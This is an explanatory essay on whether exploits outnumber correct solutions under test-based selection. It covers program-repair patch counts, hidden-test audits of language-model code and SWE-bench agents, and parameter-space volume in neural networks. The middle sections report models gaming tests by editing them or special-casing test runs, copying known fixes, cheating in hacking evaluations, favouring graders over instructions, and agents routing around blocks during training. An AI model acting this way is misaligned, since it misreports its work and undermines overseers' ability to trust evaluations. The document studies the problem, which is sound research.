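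Their detailed results for Prophet in the basic space show how the totals arise:

| | Php | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Defects examined | 13 | 11 |
| Plausible patches found | 285 | 2,564 |
| Correct patches found | 18 | 7 |
| Plausible patches per correct one | 16 | 366 |
| Defects with mostly wrong plausible patches | 6 | 8 |
| Defects with only correct plausible patches | 5 | 0 |

(The text of the paper gives three php defects for which every plausible patch was correct, but this space has five.)

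The majority claim is true of the pooled patches, about 99 percent of which are wrong. The imbalance is smaller when each defect is counted separately. Prophet found plausible patches for 22 defects. Wrong patches were in the majority for 14 of them and correct patches for six, and the other two had equal numbers of each.

Three libtiff defects account for 89 percent of the plausible patches outside php, and one of them accounts for 1,703 patches. Without libtiff, the ratio for programs outside php falls from 366 to 57.

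### How much stronger tests help

Long and Rinard attribute php's lower ratio of wrong to correct patches to its test suite, which has 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark. Going by their counts, this seems to be only part of the reason. In the basic space, wrong patches that passed were about a quarter as common among php's candidates as among the other programs', but correct patches were about six times as common. Together these differences make the ratio about 25 times lower for php, and a stronger test suite can explain only the first difference.

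The number of tests is also a crude measure of a suite's strength. The compression program gzip has only 12 tests, and Prophet found 14 plausible patches for its one defect in this group. Libtiff has 78 tests but let through at least 250 patches for each of its three defects. A suite's strength depends on whether any test exercises the code that a wrong patch damages. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested patches with tests that the repair systems had not used, and found that patch quality rose with the coverage of the suite used for the repair. Novice programmers also wrote fixes that passed the tests they had but failed others.

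Systems other than SPR and Prophet also find large numbers of plausible patches. *Ultra-Large Repair Search Space with Automatically Mined Templates* (Martinez and Monperrus, 2017) describes a system built to find as many as possible for a standard collection of Java bugs. It found 8,935 patches for 77 of the 356 bugs, an average of 116 for each of the 77. This shows how loosely the tests constrain the code, but the total does not separate correct patches from incorrect ones.

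### Searches that were no better than random

If the search claim is right, a system will usually return a wrong patch when most plausible patches are wrong. Results from the early repair systems seem to support this. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches reported for GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They used the original benchmark of 105 defects, though 36 of these are deliberate changes to a program's functionality.

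| System | Patches checked | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the reported patches did not pass the tests properly. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, whatever its output. For php, the testing software ran its test script on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a success. Closing these loopholes in the software that applied the tests removed about 70 percent of the patches.

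Of the 181 patches that really were plausible, only 12 were correct, and 90 percent amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues explain that often only one test exercises a faulty feature, so a patch that removes the feature passes the whole suite. Some patches for libtiff removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which brought back a security hole that lets an attacker run arbitrary code.

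The three systems had little to guide them toward better patches. Most of these defects caused only one test to fail, so an unpatched program scored one point below a perfect patch, and GenProg's score could not measure partial progress between them. RSRepair, which tries edits at random, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete or skip code. It tries fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, in both cases at least as many as any of the three earlier systems. Deleting code is sometimes the right repair, so even these edits are not always exploits.

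These results support the search claim less strongly than they appear to. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty testing software, added tests to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After two more tests ruled those out, it produced none. In the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, by contrast, better scores eventually led GenProg to proper repairs.

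One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained hardly any correct patches. SPR's space had correct patches for 20 of the 105 benchmark defects, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's space. For most defects, GenProg could return only an exploit or nothing. Its failures are therefore weak evidence of how often a random search picks an exploit when a correct patch is also available.

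### Trying the likeliest patches first

SPR and Prophet provide that comparison, because their basic space contains a correct patch for 19 defects. Both rank their candidates before testing them. SPR follows hand-written rules, such as trying changes to branch conditions first. In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard describe how Prophet learns a model of correct code from patches that human programmers made to other software, then ranks candidates by how likely they are to be correct.

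The first patch to pass was correct for 11 of the 19 defects with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. Picking at random from Prophet's plausible patches for each defect would have been right for about 7 of the 19, on average. The search claim therefore fails for Prophet, which usually returned a correct patch even though about 99 percent of its plausible patches across all the defects were wrong.

Even the random pick succeeds for more than a third of the defects, although only about 1 percent of the pooled patches are correct. In the pooled figure, the libtiff defect with 1,703 plausible patches counts 1,703 times as much as a php defect with one. A repair system returns one patch per defect, so the average over defects is a better estimate of how often its patches will be correct.

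Long and Rinard also calculated how many defects a developer would find a correct patch for by reading up to ten plausible patches per defect and stopping at the first correct one. For php, the developer would find correct patches for 11 defects using Prophet's order and an average of 10.4 using random order. For the other programs, the figures are 5 and 2.1. Ranking helped more where exploits were more abundant. It raises the share of correct patches among the early proposals, q(I) in the odds formula, even if the test suite stays the same.

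The ranking was far from perfect. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury found in *Angelix* that many of SPR's plausible repairs still deleted functionality. Observing a program's normal runs can also narrow the search. A system called ClearView learns conditions that usually hold during those runs, such as limits on a variable's value, and generates patches that enforce a condition when an attack violates it. ClearView blocked attacks on nine of ten security holes in Firefox, and Long and Rinard note that it needed to evaluate at most three patches for each of the nine. At least four of those nine patches were correct, although ClearView aims only to keep the program running safely.

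### Why larger search spaces yielded fewer correct fixes

The largest search space contains correct patches for five more defects than the basic one, yet both systems found fewer of them:

| System and space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch passed first | Wrong patch passed first | Nothing passed in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, basic | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
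| Prophet, basic | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Long and Rinard identify two causes. A larger space contains more wrong patches that can pass the tests before the correct one does, and it contains more candidates of every kind, which take time to test. Prophet lost seven more defects to each cause. The search claim describes only the first. The second would occur even if every wrong patch failed the tests, though weak tests make it worse, because a system can reject a wrong patch at the first test it fails but has to run the entire suite on one that passes.

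One of the extra kinds of edit nearly isolates the first cause. It lets the systems write more elaborate conditions, such as whether one variable is greater than another. In the 200-statement space, adding these conditions made no further defects fixable and caused no extra timeouts, but it roughly quadrupled the number of plausible patches each system found. Prophet's successes fell from 15 to 11, while SPR's stayed at 11. Extra exploits do harm only if the search reaches them before the correct patch, so their number alone does not predict how much worse a system will do.

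### Edits, behaviors and reward functions

Long and Rinard counted edits to the code, and different edits can have the same effect. Mechtaev, Tan and colleagues examined another libtiff defect from the same benchmark. Their method could generate 56,243 versions of one faulty condition. On the test that exposed the defect, these versions produced five different sequences of true and false values, so running the test five times was enough to evaluate them all.

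Many of the apparent exploits could be a few wrong behaviors written in different ways. Of the 1,703 plausible patches for the largest libtiff defect, 1,423 change a condition, and many of those may be interchangeable. But two patches that behave alike on the tests can behave differently on other inputs, as "odd" and "even" would if the test suite did not distinguish them, so counting behaviors would require comparing the patches on those inputs too. For a search that proposes edits at random, however, the number of edits is still a better guide to what it will find than the number of behaviors.

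The 12-hour limit also adds uncertainty. Prophet evaluated about 44 percent of its candidate templates (edits with details such as the exact condition left to fill in) in the basic space, and about 4 percent in the largest. Because it tried the most promising candidates first, the rest probably contained proportionally fewer correct patches, so the ratio for a whole space could be higher than the measured one. Long and Rinard also counted plausible patches only for the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one space, leaving out the other 45, for which any passing patch would have been wrong.

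Those 45 defects have correct fixes, since the benchmark includes a corrected version of each program. The fixes were missing because a few hand-written types of edit could not produce them. A system that could make longer edits could reach more of these fixes and write each one in more ways, but longer edits would also add exploits. The ratio therefore depends on both the test suite and the permitted edits.

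For this reason, "hundreds to one" is a poor estimate for a robot's reward function. Even in this benchmark, the number of plausible patches per correct one ranges from 1 to 1,703 among defects with at least one correct patch found. Program repair also has an unusual starting point, a program that already does most of its job and often fails only one test, so a crude edit such as a deletion can get a perfect score. A robot that begins with random movements usually has to learn a good deal before it scores well, whether or not its solution is the intended one.

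Rewards are also often graded, whereas a patch either passes or fails a test suite like this one. Prophet ranks candidates using outside information, but such a ranking would not stop a maximizer from choosing a top-scoring exploit unless that information also counted in the final choice.

Language models have since largely replaced these repair systems. They learn from far more human code than Prophet did, and they can write a whole fix instead of choosing from a short list of edit types. Both differences affect which patches a system proposes, so the proportions among SPR's and Prophet's candidates cannot be used to predict how often a language model's passing patch is wrong.

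## Sampling language models: how many passing answers are wrong or gamed

Researchers can measure how many of a language model's passing answers are wrong without listing every program it might write. They sample many answers to a programming task, keep those that pass its tests, and check them against stricter tests not used in the selection. The model is the base distribution, the first tests are the proxy objective, and the stricter tests stand in for the true objective. The share of passing answers that fail the stricter tests is an estimate of how often sampling and filtering this way will return a wrong answer. This method weights each wrong answer by how often the model writes it, whereas the 2016 patch counts gave every passing edit the same weight.

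Developers also use repeated sampling to raise scores. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried it on part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects. SWE-bench grades each fix with the project's own tests. An open model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56 percent with 250. These figures count any patch that passes the tests as a solution.

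Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, from precision, the ability to pick out the right sample. On a set of math problems, a small model's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.4 percent with 10,000. But the final answer chosen by majority vote or with a reward model was right only about 41 percent of the time.

### Short programs and hidden tests

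Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often answers that pass ordinary tests are wrong. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests. They drew at least 200 answers per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They counted an answer as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the added ones.

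Weaker models' passing answers were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear on both benchmarks. But Stroebl and colleagues plot the accuracy of each model's passing answers on a scale that starts at 50 percent, so wrong answers were apparently a minority of every model's passing answers when averaged over tasks.

Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 percent of passing answers were right, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider when only these tasks were counted. More sampling cannot close the gap, because each new passing answer to a task is as likely to be wrong as the last. If a weak model's passing answers are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up with any number of samples. This was true of several of the models when compared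 with GPT-4o.

The researchers read ten false positives chosen at random and found ordinary programming mistakes. One program had to sort number words, such as "three" and "one", but dropped repeated words. A check that the output is a rearrangement of the input would have caught this. Another had to return the positive numbers in a list but cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers. A few programs failed only because they were too slow on large inputs or because the task did not say how to treat an empty list, so the hidden tests are also an imperfect guide to the true objective.

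### How a better model reverses the majority

Stroebl and colleagues also published the inputs to the odds formula for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They called a HumanEval+ task easy if the model solved it at least half the time, and hard otherwise. The model's answers were correct 87 percent of the time on easy tasks and 13 percent of the time on hard ones. Correct answers always passed the original tests, and wrong ones passed 25 percent of the time.

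On hard tasks, the odds of a correct answer to a wrong one among those that pass are therefore 0.13 × 1 to 0.87 × 0.25, so 63 percent of passing answers are wrong. On easy tasks, only 4 percent are. The table shows how the wrong share would change with a better model or with weaker tests:

| Correct share of the model's answers | Wrong share of passing answers if 25% of wrong ones pass | If 50% pass | If all pass |
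|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 63% | 77% | 87% |
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 87% | 4% | 7% | 13% |

In the first column of results, wrong answers are no longer the majority of passing answers once the model is right 20 percent of the time, with the same tests. A better model might make subtler mistakes that pass more often. But if at least half of its answers are correct and correct answers always pass, wrong answers can't outnumber correct ones among those that pass, even if every wrong answer passes.

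Sampling until an answer passes also lowers the share of passing answers that are correct. With the numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, a single attempt at each task gives a passing answer on 67 percent of tasks, and 84 percent of those answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every task gets a passing answer, but only 72 percent of them are correct. The model passes easy tasks quickly, so the later attempts all go to hard tasks, where most passing answers are wrong.

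Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in actual samples. When they assumed that a false positive does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. A formal proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so with one, extra attempts can only help.

### Wrong patches from coding agents

Coding agents are language models that can read files, run commands and edit a whole project. In an early audit of one agent's SWE-bench results, removing suspicious passes lowered its score from 12.47 percent to 3.97 percent, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). About 68 percent of its passes were therefore suspicious. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) identifies the agent's model as GPT-4. A suspicious pass may still be a correct patch, and the audit covered only one system.

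Later agents did better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on the passing patches from three agents, about 870 by their figures, and 7.8 percent failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix. These tests revealed different behavior in 29.6 percent of patches.

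A patch that behaves differently may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and judged 22 to be certainly incorrect. They estimate that 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. They had a language model write patches that looked right but contained an error, and then write tests that would reject those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 20 percent. The top-ranked agent lost 21 percent of its passes, while the runner-up, which had scored nearly the same, lost 16 percent and moved into first place.

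The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the tests are. An earlier set of added tests had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or 1 percent. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked by hand and found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the developers' fix that a correct patch need not share, and they corrected those tests. Excluding every rejection on those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15 percent. Any wrong patches that pass even the new tests would raise the true figure.

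Rates between 10 and 20 percent are far below the 99 percent in the pooled patch counts from 2016, though both come from real software with incomplete tests. The difference between GPT-4 and later agents also fits the odds formula, since later agents solve many more tasks. But these audits used different tasks and standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much higher rejection rate under another standard. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept 296 patches written by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Roughly half of the passing patches were unacceptable, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68 percent of human patches that the projects had adopted. Many rejections were about style or other code quality issues,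 so the rejection rate is not the share of patches that fail to fix the problem.

### Honest mistakes that pass

A wrong patch that passes the tests is an exploit whether the model wrote it to game the tests or made a mistake, though a mistaken patch passes by luck.

Most of the wrong patches in these audits look like mistakes. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that their tests rejected and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, with smaller numbers of type errors and other slips. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion still passed. Because it was repeated so often, this easy omission raised the share of wrong patches more than thousands of possible errors that no model would write.

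A finished patch does not show why the model wrote it. Yu and colleagues suspect that training on test results encourages shallow fixes that handle only the tested cases. But agents in the standard benchmark cannot read the tests that grade them, so it is harder for them to deliberately tailor a patch to those tests.

### Tests that correct answers fail

The calculations so far assume that correct answers always pass, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30 percent are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 4.1 percent of tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while experienced engineers put the figure at 9.4 percent. Other tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. *Engineering Reliable Coding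 Agents* (2026) describes a related audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found that in 13.6 percent of tasks, the issue and the developers' fix did not match.

If a test is too strict, most of the answers that pass it can be wrong, even for a good model. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. If all the correct answers and 25 percent of the wrong ones pass, 20 percent of passing answers are wrong. If only one in ten correct answers passes, that share rises to 71 percent. Making a test stricter lowers the share only if it rejects a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

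Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tests that no correct answer can pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests demand different results for the same input. They gave the models access to the tests and told them to follow the instructions when the tests contradicted them. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that the developers' fix and an empty patch both failed.

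GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Models passed by changing the tests or writing code that behaved differently when tested.

Honest work cannot pass these tasks by design, so every passing answer is an exploit. A rate of 76 percent therefore measures how ready and able a model is to game such a test, not how common exploits are among passing answers to ordinary tasks.

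A model's readiness to game tests can vary widely while the set of high-scoring behaviors stays the same. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 gamed 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt told it to pass all tests, but only 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. Both prompts forbade modifying the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the model flag a faulty task for a person lowered GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on the original tasks.

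Anthropic has run similar tests on later models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of gaming:

| Impossible tasks | Model | No warning | Told not to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

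The warning helped in three of the four cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 gamed the computer tasks more often with it. METR's 2025 tests also gave mixed results. According to Rogero, the model gamed the task in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer would have intended. Telling the model not to cheat left the rate at 80 percent.

### Gaming on ordinary evaluations

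Models also game tests they could pass honestly, at rates that depend on the task. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gamed every run of one research-engineering task. Gaming was more than 43 times as common in the set containing that task as in another set of software tasks. METR suggests the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the first set, but notes that the tasks in that set may also have been harder and that the surrounding software differed.

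METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it did not publish the rate. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if gamed runs count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Excluding gamed runs would remove all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the model apparently tried to cheat in every run of those tasks.

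Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text by an approved route. AISI reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports a rate of 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

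These are shares of all runs, and the share of successes that come from cheating can be very different. If 14.1 percent of runs cheat, cheating always works, and half of the honest runs succeed, a quarter of all successes come from cheating. If only 5 percent of the honest runs succeed, the share rises to 77 percent. Many attempts to cheat fail, which would lower both figures, but most successes on hard tasks can still come from cheating even when most runs are honest.

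Rogero describes an audit that did count successes directly. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 Max worked on SWE-bench Pro, and an AI auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A copied fix may be good code, so a project's maintainer could call it an unexpected but valid solution, although it is an exploit for someone measuring the model's programming ability. The 63 percent is therefore not comparable with the 20 percent of patches that Yu and colleagues found to be wrong.

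Better models make fewer honest mistakes, but the evidence is mixed on whether they game tests less. Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found a similar trend, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, which Rogero cites, more capable models gamed less. A better model proposes more correct answers, which lowers the share of exploits, but it may also be better at making a wrong answer pass. Which effect is larger may depend on the task.

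### How training can raise the share of exploits

Reinforcement learning changes the base distribution itself, because it makes whatever passes more likely in the next round. In a simplified version, each round multiplies the probability of each strategy by the rate at which it passes, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a model games the tests in 1 percent of its attempts at some hard tasks. Gaming passes 90 percent of the time and honest work passes 30 percent of the time, so the odds of gaming triple in every round:

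| Rounds of training | Attempts that game the tests | Passing answers that are gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | 45% | 71% |
| 6 | 88% | 96% |

During training, exploits go from a small minority of passing answers to a large majority, even if the model only ever uses one exploit. This happens because exploits pass more often than honest work. If honest work passed 95 percent of the time, the same training would slowly reduce gaming. Real training also improves honest work, so the outcome depends partly on whether the model learns to do the task before gaming becomes dominant. A very rare exploit may never spread, because training cannot reinforce something the model has never tried. An exploit that appears in 0.01 percent of attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of turning up in 1,000 attempts.

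In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training pushes models into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less computation there. Their explanation of the shift also doesn't rely on the number of exploits.

Unintentional mistakes can also spread through training. Developers often train models on answers that passed a test. If they collected passing answers to the hard HumanEval tasks from Llama 3.1 8B, 63 percent of their training examples would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect tests may learn to exploit the tests' weaknesses.

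Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that further trained o3 on a set of assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward. The researchers then tested whether the model would follow human instructions or the grader when the two conflicted. The model strongly favored the grader, and this preference grew as training continued. The experiment measured that preference rather than the number of gamed answers, though the preference could raise the share of exploits wherever the tests are weak.

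A 2026 experiment by the Qwen Team, a Chinese AI developer, is more directly about coding. The team compared scores on SWE-bench Verified during training with and without software that blocked reward hacking. Rogero treats the comparison as some evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. But a difference in scores does not show what share of answers were gamed, because blocking some actions could also interfere with honest work.

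When the team blocked certain actions involving GitHub, the site that hosts many of the projects, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. One exploit is enough in the simplified model, but the number available matters more here because the next rounds of training can reinforce any others the agents try.

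## Whether training lands where solutions take up the most parameter space

Training changes a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its inputs. The network's *parameter space* is the set of all possible weight settings. Many settings produce the same behavior, so one behavior among an enormous number can still fill much of parameter space. The share it fills is its *volume*. If training lands on behaviors roughly in proportion to their volume, volume is the right measure for testing the search claim.

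A single neuron with two inputs is simple enough that the share of parameter space each function takes up can be calculated exactly. Each input, x₁ or x₂, is 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. It can compute 14 different functions. If b, w₁ and w₂ are random numbers between −1 and 1, the two functions that ignore the inputs (always 0 and always 1) together take up 54 percent of the parameter space, though they are only two of the 14. The function that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 takes up 2 percent.

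Now suppose there are two training examples, in which the output should be 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Four functions fit: "both inputs are 1", "at least one input is 1", "the first input is 1" and "the second input is 1". If the designer wants "both inputs are 1", the intended function is one of the four but takes up only a seventh of the parameter space that fits both examples. Each of the other three takes up two-sevenths.

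### Why simple functions have so much volume

The imbalance is far greater in larger networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven on/off inputs and two layers of 40 neurons. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute nearly all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

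Their counts fit a rule in which the most common function has about 1 percent of the volume of parameter space, the second half as much, the third one-third as much, and so on. If the rule holds for the entire list, volumes span 39 orders of magnitude, and the 10¹⁹ most common functions, about 3 in every 10²⁰, take up half of parameter space.

All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their tables of outputs. Complex functions are exponentially more numerous, but each takes up almost no parameter space. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this to a result from information theory that caps a function's probability at 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's approximate complexity and a and b are constants for the network. The result implies that any functions a network favors must be simple, but it does not prove that the network favors any.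 The bias toward simple functions helps only when the right answer is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the same kind of network on more complex target functions, its error on new inputs rose.

One source of the extra volume is that a large network can contain a small one. If the small network does all the work, the connections from the spare neurons must stay close to zero, but the spare neurons' other weights can take almost any value. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, use this fact to analyze what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Suppose the large network has D layers of W neurons, and a network with d layers of w neurons can already compute the true function. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the random pick errs on at most a fraction

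wdWD / n

of new inputs, where n is the number of training examples. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and a true function that needs only three layers of ten, wdWD is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights between its layers, so this is a much smaller requirement than one example per weight.

Madhow and Wang show that if a fraction ε of the training labels are wrong, the bound levels off at roughly W × ε, however much data there is. At a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand is enough to remove the guarantee, though the network might still do well in practice.

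### How closely training follows volume

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD finds the same functions as picking weights at random would. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each one classified every training example correctly. They then recorded each network's answers on a set of test inputs and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared.

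They compared these frequencies with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same pattern. The two agreed closely across several network types, datasets and variants of SGD. The estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with high probability and low error. Smaller differences remained, some of which depended on batch size and optimizer. The estimates relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and all the tasks had two classes.

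In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradient descent. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a setting classifies all the training data correctly. They found that it did about as well as SGD on new data when the training set was small, the only case where guessing is feasible.

Later tests gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews work by Peleg and Hein, who found that guess-and-check did worse than SGD. They attributed the earlier result to how the networks were initialized and how the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) was normalized. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and a method from molecular physics, and found that typical networks with low training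 error often matched or outperformed SGD-trained networks on new data.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights could be only −1 or 1, the smallest of which had about 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Their program moved among these settings and increasingly avoided any combination of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. How strongly it had to avoid each combination to visit them all equally gives an estimate of how many settings have that combination. Using 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing, they found that SGD's advantage over a typical network that fit the data generally shrank as the training set grew.

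The odds formula for sampling and filtering shows why more data should help a random search. Suppose the intended function fills one-millionth of parameter space and every other network errs on at least 5 percent of new examples. A bad network then fits n training examples with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, so the expected odds are at least:

| Training examples | Intended to bad networks, by volume |
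|---|---|
| 200 | 1 to 35 |
| 300 | 5 to 1 |
| 400 | 800 to 1 |

Bad networks start with nearly all the volume but lose their majority between 200 and 300 examples. The calculation assumes that bad networks make mistakes on the kind of data used for training. Training examples can't rule out a network that is wrong only on some other kind of data, however many examples there are.

The shape of the network matters as well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) theoretically studies a simplified model in which the network fills in a matrix. In this model, guess-and-check gets worse as the network becomes wider but improves as it becomes deeper. Gradient descent provably does better than guess-and-check when the network is wide.

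### Bad networks close to good ones

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, showed that training avoids networks that generalize poorly even when they are nearby. They trained a network to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, saving its weights every ten passes through the data. From each saved point, they continued training with a "poisoned" loss, which rewarded right answers on the training data and wrong answers on a second set of examples. Near every saved point, this produced a network with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53 percent test accuracy, compared with 98.5 percent for ordinary training and 50 percent for guessing.

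The poisoned networks are exploits, and there are an enormous number of them. Critics of counting arguments about scheming have used this fact in a parody argument that neural networks must always overfit. Huang and colleagues tried eleven gradient-based training methods and two others on photographs, and all thirteen methods did far better than a simple linear model, so training's avoidance of the poisoned networks does not depend on one particular optimizer.

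One explanation for why training finds networks that generalize well is that they are surrounded by a larger volume of low-loss parameter space. If one region is 1 percent wider than another in each of a million directions, its volume is about 10⁴³²¹ times larger. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both fit the training data perfectly, but their test accuracies were 97.1 percent and 28.2 percent. The low-loss region around networks that generalized well had at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the region around those that generalized badly.

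This compares one good region with one bad region, but the totals also depend on how many regions of each kind there are. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that individual regions do not have to be large if there are many of them. A test set of 26,000 images in ten classes has 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, nearly all of them bad, so a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ does not by itself show that good networks have most of the volume. The random-sampling experiments are better evidence on that question because they count every region at once.

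Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, refined the measurement. They measured how far they could move a trained network's weights in random directions before its outputs changed by more than a small cutoff, then computed a volume from those distances. The distance is much longer in a few directions, which random sampling nearly always misses, so they also favored directions in which the network seemed less sensitive. They estimate that random initial weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model, have a one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of landing in the region around the trained model.

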